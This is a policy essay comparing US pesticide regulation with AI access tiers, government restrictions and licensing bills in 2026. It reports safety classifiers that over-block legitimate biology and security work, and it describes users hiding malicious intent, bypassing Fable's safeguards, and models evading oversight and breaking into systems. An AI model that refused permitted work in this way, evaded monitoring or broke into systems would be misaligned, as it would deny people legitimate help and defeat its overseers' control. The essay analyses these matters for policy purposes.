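Supporters of the ruling also argue that EPA is better qualified than a jury to judge the science. A large Bayer shareholder makes this case in *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'* by Feeley and Wind (2026). He has a financial interest, but the argument is reasonable. A jury hears about one sick person, while EPA can consider everyone exposed and the benefits to growers. EPA's view of glyphosate has also lasted through administrations of both parties, and other regulators share it.

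The argument is weaker for pesticides that EPA has itself linked to cancer, though *Durnell* protects their makers too. The 1.4% rate in the Center's count suggests that EPA seldom uses cancer warnings. The count doesn't prove that all those products need one, because a "likely" carcinogen may pose little risk if the user's exposure is tiny.

Critics worry most about approvals that go out of date. The majority considered this concern "amply addressed", because companies must report new evidence of harm, EPA can demand more data, and anyone may petition the agency and go to court if it refuses. But EPA's reviews of older pesticides have run years late, and the resulting safety measures have often been slow to reach labels. For glyphosate, the Court deferred to EPA's judgment four years after another court had vacated the agency's latest decision.

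A successful petition can also change only future labels. It does not compensate anyone who became ill while the old label was in force, so users bear the harm caused by EPA's delay. A law that licensed AI models would have to specify whether a licence similarly protects the developer from lawsuits, though the pesticide sources do not make this comparison.

Lawsuits can also produce evidence that a regulator lacks, since plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal documents and question its scientists under oath. *Bates* described such suits as a "catalyst" that encourages makers to track injuries. *Durnell* will end less of this if claims about defective design survive. In the St. Louis trial, the women's lawyer could still argue that Monsanto had never tested Roundup properly. But fewer people will sue if their chances are poor, and the settlement will keep many of the remaining claims from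 reaching trial.

The threat of damages can lead a company to change its product as well as its label. Monsanto has phased out glyphosate in the Roundup it sells to households. EPA had not required this, so the company most likely did it to limit future lawsuits. The change may have prevented some cancers if IARC is right about the hazard, but if EPA is right, gardeners lost an effective weedkiller for no health benefit.

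## Access tiers for AI models in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government

Bayer, Monsanto's owner, took glyphosate out of household Roundup without an order from EPA. In 2026 the leading AI companies similarly chose which capabilities to offer the public and which to keep for customers they had vetted. They could do so because of structured access, which keeps the model on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. A customer's access tier, or level of permission, determines which capabilities they can use.

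Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run tiered access programmes for computer security and biology. The companies wrote the rules themselves, though the US government now helps decide who gets some of the riskiest capabilities.

### Anthropic's tiers for security work

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work because attackers could use the same abilities as defenders. Smaller AI systems called classifiers do the blocking by checking requests and answers. In September 2026, a classifier interrupted a session run by Van de Meer, a German technology blogger, and a weaker model took over. He applied for verification the same day. His *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so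 a harmless question can trigger them.

Anthropic also sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public gets it as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while vetted organisations can use it as Mythos 5.2. EPA separated household and professional rat poisons more completely, because the household products did not contain the banned ingredients. Fable has the same abilities as Mythos, so anyone who gets past its safeguards can use the abilities meant for vetted organisations.

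For six months, security workers had two ways to have fewer requests blocked. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that protect critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, the company combined them into one programme with three tiers. All three offer the same models, including Mythos, but with different safeguards. The table follows Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Red teams and penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do.

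| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a professional record, such as accreditation or certified testers | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
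| Security controls | Multi-factor login; software keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| User limit | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Same | Same |
| Work for clients | Separate approval | Separate approval | Separate approval |
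| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived software keys.

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one piece of evidence, such as a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates. It must also have public information about its services and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

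Anthropic's software can keep an account inactive until an administrator has fixed the login settings, but for background checks on employees, Anthropic relies on applicants to attest that they have done them.

Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but users can evade this rule by hiding their intent. Anthropic warns that the classifiers remaining in the programme may block even approved work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) therefore overstates the access when it describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance and get Claude without its filters.

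### One software flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also vets people and organisations before relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) shows how its models responded to the same kind of request at each level of access. The example involves a flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, that the tool's makers disclosed in December 2025. Defenders often reproduce a known flaw in a test environment to check that a repair works.

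The user first asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, with documentation. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the chat as a possible security risk or declines to write the demonstration and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the demonstration, including a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

The user then asks for a test against a live website. Trusted Access is not enough for this request, and the model instead offers to help check systems that the user owns. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a tool to attack the live website and tests it successfully on the local server.

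This published example does not show the user proving that they have permission to attack the website. The safeguards are mainly outside the conversation and include vetting customers, limiting approved uses and monitoring for misuse. A dishonest employee of an approved firm could therefore send the same request as an honest one. OpenAI says that to widen access, it will need more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

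OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often, rather than to be much better at hacking. OpenAI recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defenders and kept the Cyber version for a limited preview aimed at those responsible for critical infrastructure. It still blocks Trusted Access users from stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection, while organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing.

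OpenAI has since developed a successor. In November, Anthropic listed GPT-6 Cyber in a comparison of security scores, which suggests that OpenAI has kept a separate model for this work.

### Biology gets its own gate

Approval for security work does not relax Anthropic's safeguards for biology, just as a commercial applicator's certificate for treating lawns does not cover fumigating buildings.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a less capable Opus model, a switch the company calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected to frustrate legitimate users but considered the possible harm catastrophic. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

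A classifier that blocks everything resembling weapons work will also block much medical research, because harmless and harmful biology can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier, retrained on rules that describe harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Users could now get answers about lab results and symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. The classifier still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

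The 85% figure measures how much less often the safeguard interrupts people, not how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for what the classifier missed.

Professional biologists needed a different route. In late August Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give them Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program offers life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. By November its members could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

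OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is a similar scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder useful research.

### The government steps in, June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic announced Fable 5 for the general public and offered Mythos 5 to the organisations already in its restricted programme. Within days it took both models offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says the ban used export-control powers and covered foreigners living in the United States. He says Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it found the ban too complex to enforce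 user by user.

Earlier that month Trump had signed an executive order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though the order described companies' participation as voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI restricted the release of its new Sol model at the administration's request (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Winnipeg Free Press). OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that people might combine the model with other tools in ways it had not foreseen.

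Mythos 5 returned first. On 27 June, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations were regaining access. Anthropic described them as a set of US organisations.

Fable 5 soon followed. It came back with tighter safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the government had lifted the export controls by the time Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research tool. The company dates that launch to June, so the controls lasted less than three weeks. Londoño reports that OpenAI's delayed model had also come out by mid-July.

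The government kept a role after the controls ended. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), the government and Anthropic jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier.

FIFRA offers a precedent for acting quickly, because since 1964 the government has been able to suspend a pesticide that poses an imminent hazard. But FIFRA also defines the risk that justifies action and gives the company a procedure for contesting that action, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

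### Certified applicators and verified users

Neither company presents its programme as a version of FIFRA. The comparison here is based on the two sets of rules, not on a published source.

| | Certified pesticide applicators | Users in Anthropic's security programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | EPA sets the minimum, and states run most programmes | Anthropic, with the US government involved in the top tier |
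| What applicants must show | Competence, by exam or, for many farmers, a course | Identity, purpose and account security, plus a professional record for the upper tiers |
| Renewal | At least every five years | No fixed interval stated |
| After a refusal or removal | Generally a hearing, then the courts | After a refusal, a new application after seven days; no appeal described |
| Records | The applicator records each restricted use and keeps the record for two years | Anthropic keeps data on use, by default for 30 days with Mythos |
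| Supervision | Uncertified workers may use most restricted products under a certified applicator | The customer's administrator assigns access |
| Penalties | Fines, and prison for knowing violations | Reduced or lost access |
| Own work and client work | Farmers treating their own crops need less proof and face smaller penalties | Each service for clients needs its own approval |

The biggest difference is in what each gatekeeper checks. A pesticide exam tests competence, so it guards mainly against accidents and gives little evidence of whether the person will obey the rules. Anthropic checks who the applicant is, why they want access and whether a thief could take over the account. It requires no exam or certificate for Defense Access. Red Team applicants may show that their testers hold professional certificates, but they can often offer other evidence instead.

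Verifying applicants instead of examining them makes sense if the main danger is deliberate misuse, because a skilled criminal might do well on an exam. But verification would not have stopped Jose Rivera, the Terminix manager who knew the rules on methyl bromide and broke them while working for a well-known firm. An applicant's record of legitimate professional work is only modest evidence of what an employee will do next.

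Supervision is stricter in the upper tiers than in the lowest. An organisation with Red Team or Specialized Access may add only members of the team it named in its application. If it exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. On a Team plan, which is for smaller groups, Defense Access applies automatically to every user. One approval can therefore cover colleagues Anthropic never checked, and the guide does not require a verified person to oversee them. FIFRA at least makes a certified applicator responsible for instructing uncertified workers.

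Both systems treat client work separately. Anthropic's basic approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, so a penetration-testing firm needs a second approval before it can use the programme to serve customers. The firm usually provides a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and review the results, and the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Similarly, a homeowner who hires an exterminator gets a treated house without being given the pesticide.

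A firm with Defense Access may also apply to build a security product on the model, provided that customers can't direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept products that customers can prompt freely. By contrast, a commercial pesticide applicator doesn't need a new certificate for each service in the same category. Anthropic's approach gives it more control over indirect access but creates more paperwork for firms that only do client work.

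The rules on appeals differ more sharply. A state generally has to give an applicator notice and a hearing before it takes away a certificate, while Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant Anthropic refuses can reapply after a week with better evidence. Reapplying is quick and easy, and it helps if the first application lacked a document, but it helps much less if Anthropic misjudged the applicant, because Anthropic also decides the second application.

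### Usage policies and binding labels

The nearest equivalent to a pesticide label is the developer's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone who submits anything to its models, including people who use another company's product built on Claude. A pesticide label similarly binds the person spraying, even if someone else bought the container.

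Pesticide labels and Anthropic's usage policy differ in who writes them and what happens to people who violate them. EPA approves each pesticide's label, while Anthropic writes one policy for all its services and revises it when it sees new risks. Anthropic can therefore respond faster than EPA did with dicamba, whose label reached its present form only after years of crop damage and two court defeats. But users have no formal right to comment before the policy changes, and the company doesn't have to show a court that it weighed the costs and benefits.

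Disobeying a pesticide label is a federal offence even if nobody gets hurt, but violating the Usage Policy is not in itself an offence. The company may warn users who violate it, slow their service, suspend them or ban them permanently. Some misuse, such as breaking into a computer, is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. A banned user who has done no provable harm can try another developer's model, whereas FIFRA applies to pesticide users whichever brand they choose.

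Anthropic also uses classifiers that can stop a prohibited answer before the user sees it, so it doesn't depend only on users obeying its rules. Similarly, paraquat's closed containers make it hard to pour the weedkiller into a bottle. The classifiers also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic deliberately leaves a safety margin. FIFRA is more lenient about low-risk departures from the label, and lets a farmer use less than the stated dose without asking permission.

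### Monitoring users and cutting them off

Unlike a pesticide maker, an AI developer can examine requests as they arrive and cut off a suspicious account the same day. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, so most applicants cannot get access through Amazon Bedrock, which does not yet support such review.

Anthropic's records of Mythos use are far more detailed than a farmer's spraying records, but by default Anthropic keeps them for 30 days, compared with two years for the farmer's. If a victim discovers an intrusion six months after it happened, the ordinary records of how the attacker used the model may be gone.

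Some customers are also exempt from Anthropic's data retention. The company plans to let eligible organisations store prompts and responses on infrastructure they control, where automated systems would still check for misuse. This protects confidential work, such as details of unfixed flaws, but gives outside investigators less to examine unless the customer cooperates.

Even complete records may not show whether the user had permission. A request to test a bank's server looks the same whether or not the bank has agreed to the test. The developer could ask for a contract in every case, but this would slow defenders responding to an attack. Both companies instead check customers in advance and then look for signs of misuse. These measures don't work for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

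Cutting off access can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. When courts struck down dicamba's registrations in 2020 and 2024, EPA let farmers use stock they had already bought. Fable 5's customers had no stock to use up, so they lost the model as soon as Anthropic shut it down, including the Americans whom the directive did not target. A government could act both quickly and fairly by restricting a model's dangerous uses while letting low-risk ones continue, if the developer could reliably separate them.

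### Charges of favouritism

In June, before Anthropic published its tiers, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organisations privately lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. More than 200 companies and governments had access by then. A security firm with the best model may find flaws that its rivals can't, so a developer that chooses its customers also influences which security firms succeed. Axios pointed out that selective access lets developers earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

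A state agriculture department gains little from certifying one more farmer, while Anthropic charges for every use of Mythos. The company therefore has a reason to admit too many people, or to favour large customers over small ones. It also has a reason to be careful, since a serious attack by a verified user would damage its reputation and invite regulation.

The October rules partly answer the charge. Individuals can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid plan, and small testing firms have a stated route to Red Team Access. Applicants now know what evidence to gather instead of lobbying for a place. OpenAI likewise says it expects to broaden access as verification and monitoring improve. But meeting Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access does not guarantee approval, and neither company's programme description includes the number of applicants refused or the reasons. Without that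 information, outsiders can't check whether the companies apply their rules evenly.

Londoño argues that the government's June restrictions had no public standard, that officials justified them with verbal evidence and that companies had no way to appeal. He says such a system invites retaliation and cronyism. That suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk. But the lawsuit does not prove that politics drove the directive, and OpenAI also had to limit a release despite its better relationship with the administration.

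Londoño opposes advance approval of AI models in general, but he thinks even a formal licensing system would have been better than what happened, since an agency would have had to publish its reasons and hear objections. The administration responded in June that the vetting was voluntary and that it was working with the companies on the risks. That does not explain why Anthropic received a directive it could not decline. Officials could more plausibly have argued that publishing the details of a dangerous weakness would help attackers. This would justify keeping the method secret, but not the standard a model has to meet.

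### How good is the evidence?

Critics also doubted that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. The concern arose from another company's claims that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model. He told reporters that he found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones (Winnipeg Free Press). Stamos has a stake in the market because he works for an AI security company, but many other security experts also criticised the government. If he is right, withdrawing Fable inconvenienced its users and did little to hinder attackers, but the government published no evidence that would let others check his conclusion.

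People who worry that Anthropic's models are too dangerous have criticized the company's own evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence to assess chemical and biological risks. The reviewers suggest giving the model more computing power during tests, or explaining why the existing amount is enough, since a model tested with too little may look less capable than it is. They also say that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had let third parties examine a similar version of the model for some other risks.

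Pesticide companies also supply their own safety studies, but EPA can audit those studies or demand more. The review of Mythos 5.1 recommends that third parties verify Anthropic's main claims or do their own assessment.

The evidence of benefits is more concrete. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October in its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of all these flaws had so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners (Claims Journal).

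Defenders clearly found the models useful. The count does not show how many flaws they had repaired, or how many they would have found with a public model. A test like FIFRA's would need both figures, because it would have to weigh the extra defensive benefit of vetted access against the risk that one approved user uses the model to attack someone else.

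## Proposals to license AI models and bind their users

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their access tiers and could abandon them. Several members of Congress want to replace them with legal duties, and at least one group of researchers has looked to pesticide law for a precedent. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied "internal deployment", in which a company makes an AI system available only to itself. They worried that the most capable models would run inside companies long before outsiders could examine them.

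One review of how other industries control dangerous products before sale covers the rules for pathogens, industrial chemicals, pesticides, test reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. Its example from FIFRA is the experimental use permit, which lets a company test an unregistered pesticide within set limits. The review points out that EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are inadequate, so a regulator can intervene well before a product reaches the market.

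The paper slightly overstates the permit requirement. It says that testing cannot begin without a permit, but EPA presumes that tests on ten acres or less don't need one. A faithful AI version would therefore not require permits for small experiments. The paper's proposal to limit who inside a company may use a model is based on EPA's rules for new industrial chemicals, not on pesticide law. Under those rules, a company that wants to test the market must state the maximum number of people who will receive the substance. The paper addresses its recommendations to AI companies and leaves government licensing for others to consider.

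Few authors have compared AI licensing with pesticide regulation, and one long report that does so gives pesticides less than a page. Most proposals to license AI borrow from drug approval instead. *Certified Safe* (2024) opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 because its maker had tested its flavour but not its toxicity. The paper's proposed licensing scheme, however, follows aircraft certification. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) draws on the regulation of nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and would sort models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards.

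Drug law is a poor precedent for controlling users, because a US doctor may generally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that is not on its label. FIFRA is a better precedent for binding both the maker and the user, since a farmer who sprays a pesticide on a crop not listed on its label breaks federal law.

### When approval before sale works

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether approval regulation would suit the most advanced models. Under approval regulation, the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results of required experiments. They concluded that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit badly. Their reasons imply that approval works best when regulators can define the product, measure its harm, run tests that predict what will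 happen in use, and count on the harm staying with the product. The comparisons with pesticides below are inferred from the earlier cases, not taken from the paper.

EPA approves a pesticide with a specific formula for stated uses, and the product sold has the formula the agency examined. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, filters and tools from week to week, so the product in use may differ from the one a regulator examined. FIFRA also relies on the seller's intended purpose to identify pesticides, but that test doesn't help with a general-purpose model, because companies sell it for almost everything.

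AI bills often define the product by the computing power used to make it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A developer can estimate that number in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of such thresholds among the main obstacles to licensing, because they may cover safe models. They can also miss a smaller model trained specifically for harmful work.

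Harm is harder to measure for AI than for most pesticides. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks as Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the outcomes. EPA knew the daily dose at which isocycloseram began to kill bees, but nobody has a similar figure for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups do cite incidents from summer 2026 in which models evaded oversight and broke into computer systems.

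But pesticide regulators often work with poor measurements too. After decades of research, EPA and its critics still disagree about whether paraquat is linked to Parkinson's disease. Hacking is probably the AI risk most like a pesticide hazard, since evaluators can test whether a model exploits a known flaw and past attacks show how much damage intrusions can do. For other AI risks, a regulator would have to rely much more on judgment.

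Monsanto's trials of dicamba on two small fields were poor predictors of its effects in actual use, because they could not reproduce thousands of farmers spraying at once in hot weather. Tests of an AI model have the same limitation, because a few evaluators must anticipate what millions of users will try. *Certified Safe* accepts that regulators would need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each, and treats both as unsolved problems.

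Testing also takes time and staff. In the time EPA took to decide on isocycloseram, an AI model would become several generations out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's ideas for federal law, warns that a requirement to pass an assessment will constrain developers only to the extent that the government's testing centre has the people and tools to keep up. It adds that the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. EPA's pesticide office has far more applicants than that.

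Pesticides resemble AI more than drugs do in that their harm can spread beyond the user. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas dicamba drifts onto neighbours' crops and rat poison reaches owls that eat poisoned rodents. But a gallon of pesticide can contaminate only a limited area, and EPA can order dealers to stop selling or moving their stock. A thief who copies a model has the entire product and can copy it again at almost no cost.

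Carpenter and Ezell also raise the difficulty that many different actors build, adapt and run an AI system. FIFRA helps most with this problem. It gives the registrant, the dealer and the applicator separate duties, so EPA does not have to hold one company responsible for everything that happens to a pesticide from manufacture to use.

### Three bills in Congress

Licensing was an early proposal in AI policy, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it before the Senate in 2023. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government later turned against strict rules, and a narrower consensus formed around having companies write and publish safety frameworks.

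By December 2026 stronger proposals were back in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
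| Stage | Introduced in December | Introduced in July, since revised | Discussion draft |
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
| Who evaluates the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
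| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Of the three proposals, the MONITOR Act is the most like pesticide registration, because a developer would need permission before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff announced the act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

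One weakness of the pesticide system is that the applicant chooses and pays the testing laboratory. Outside verifiers for AI models would avoid some of this problem, but how much depends on who hires them. A verifier that needs repeat business from five developers has a reason to be lenient, as a testing laboratory does.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, into law and given it its own funding. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the parts on advanced models as a separate bill on 23 July, with four cosponsors. That version placed heavier duties on developers that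 spend more on AI. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The SAFE AI Act is the most extensive of these proposals. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would address Stix and colleagues' concern about internal use. CAISI could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Under FIFRA, EPA can refuse to register a new insecticide, but it can't limit how fast a company develops new ones.

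*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that violators would face civil penalties. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Congress has misjudged such timetables before, including the one it set in 1972 for re-examining older pesticides.

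All three bills put their main duties on developers. None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would certify users, make them follow a developer's instructions or punish them for misuse. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating users, since it would cover developers when they run models on their own research.

The proposals' sponsors may see little need to regulate users directly, because a law that binds a developer hosting its own model indirectly constrains its users. But the proposals have no equivalent of FIFRA's misuse offence, which doesn't require prosecutors to prove damage.

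Congress could create an AI misuse offence by making it illegal to violate a model's usage policy, but a company would then be writing criminal law. The Supreme Court was wary of a similar result in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where it interpreted the main federal hacking law narrowly, partly because a broad reading would have made criminals of millions of people who break the rules for using a work computer or a website. The pesticide label avoids some of this problem because EPA approves the text. An AI misuse offence would also need a public body to approve the binding rules, and those rules would have to be much shorter than a typical usage policy.

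The bills also differ from FIFRA on lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Durnell* protects pesticide makers from some claims over labels that EPA has approved. Leaving stronger state laws in force makes similar protection for AI developers less likely. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harm the part of OpenAI's plan that would create consequences for breaching the other duties, but says OpenAI stated it only as a principle.

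### Europe's duty to follow the instructions

The European Union already has a rule for users that resembles FIFRA's. Article 26 of its AI Act (2024) requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to take measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure.

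Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if following the instructions may create a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. Nobody yet knows how well the instructions will work as binding rules.

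| | FIFRA | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions | The registrant, subject to EPA's approval | The provider, usually without a public authority's approval |
| Who must follow them | Every user, including householders | Organisations and professionals |
| Proof of competence | A certificate for restricted products | Suitable competence and training, with no general certificate |
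| Records | Two years for restricted products | At least six months for logs |
| Using the product for a new purpose | Usually a violation, if the label doesn't list the crop or site | Can make the deployer legally responsible as a provider |

The last row shows that the EU and FIFRA treat adaptation differently. In the EU, a business that turns a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of the company that made it. Under FIFRA, a farmer can't gain permission to spray an unlisted crop by taking on Syngenta's duties. The EU's approach suits software, because businesses often buy it to adapt it, but it depends on the business recognising that its new use is high-risk.

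The European duty applies mainly to organisations that use AI to make decisions about people or to run important equipment. It would do little about a criminal who uses a chatbot to write attack code, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, and chatbots are not sold for committing crimes. A similar rule would not have covered the methyl parathion sprayers either, because the insecticide was intended for use on cotton.

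### Regulating the use or the model

Some critics of licensing think the law should regulate how people use models, not the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, made this case in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models that the governor later vetoed. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. In his view, the motor's maker can't foresee every machine it will go into, and holding the maker responsible for all of them would discourage people from making motors.

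Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, added a political argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared models to general-purpose computing tools, which nobody can guarantee to be safe in every use. He argued that strict licensing would leave the most powerful tools with a few large companies and governments, and that this concentration of power was a danger in itself. Justice Thomas expressed a milder version of the same worry when he complained that pesticide registration protects large companies from small competitors.

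The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a statute drafted by Dean Ball (2025), takes a middle position. It would require developers to be transparent about advanced systems and would rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop through lawsuits, to hold people accountable. A three-year national learning period would hold off a patchwork of precautionary rules. Ball acknowledges in the draft that ungoverned systems can amplify malice "at digital speed".

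The strongest argument for controlling the model itself is that some harms cannot be undone. A law against releasing a pathogen does little good after someone has released one, especially if that person expected to die or never to be found. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to act before a model is released: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once people have the model, and models spread quickly.

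In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen say that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how open to be. Jacobs also objects to self-regulation, saying that "No industry gets to police itself". The groups want the government to set binding standards and require independent evaluations before a model is used inside or outside the company that made it.

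The pesticide cases support parts of both arguments. Ng is right that the maker often can't foresee the use, and Monsanto did not foresee how dicamba would behave on millions of acres. But FIFRA still regulates the maker, by licensing the product for particular uses. That is somewhere between regulating a technology, like Ng's motor, and regulating an application, like his blender. Howard's concern about concentration also has some support, since dicamba-tolerant seed brought Monsanto close to a monopoly, though farmers' fear of drift contributed more to this than the cost of registration.

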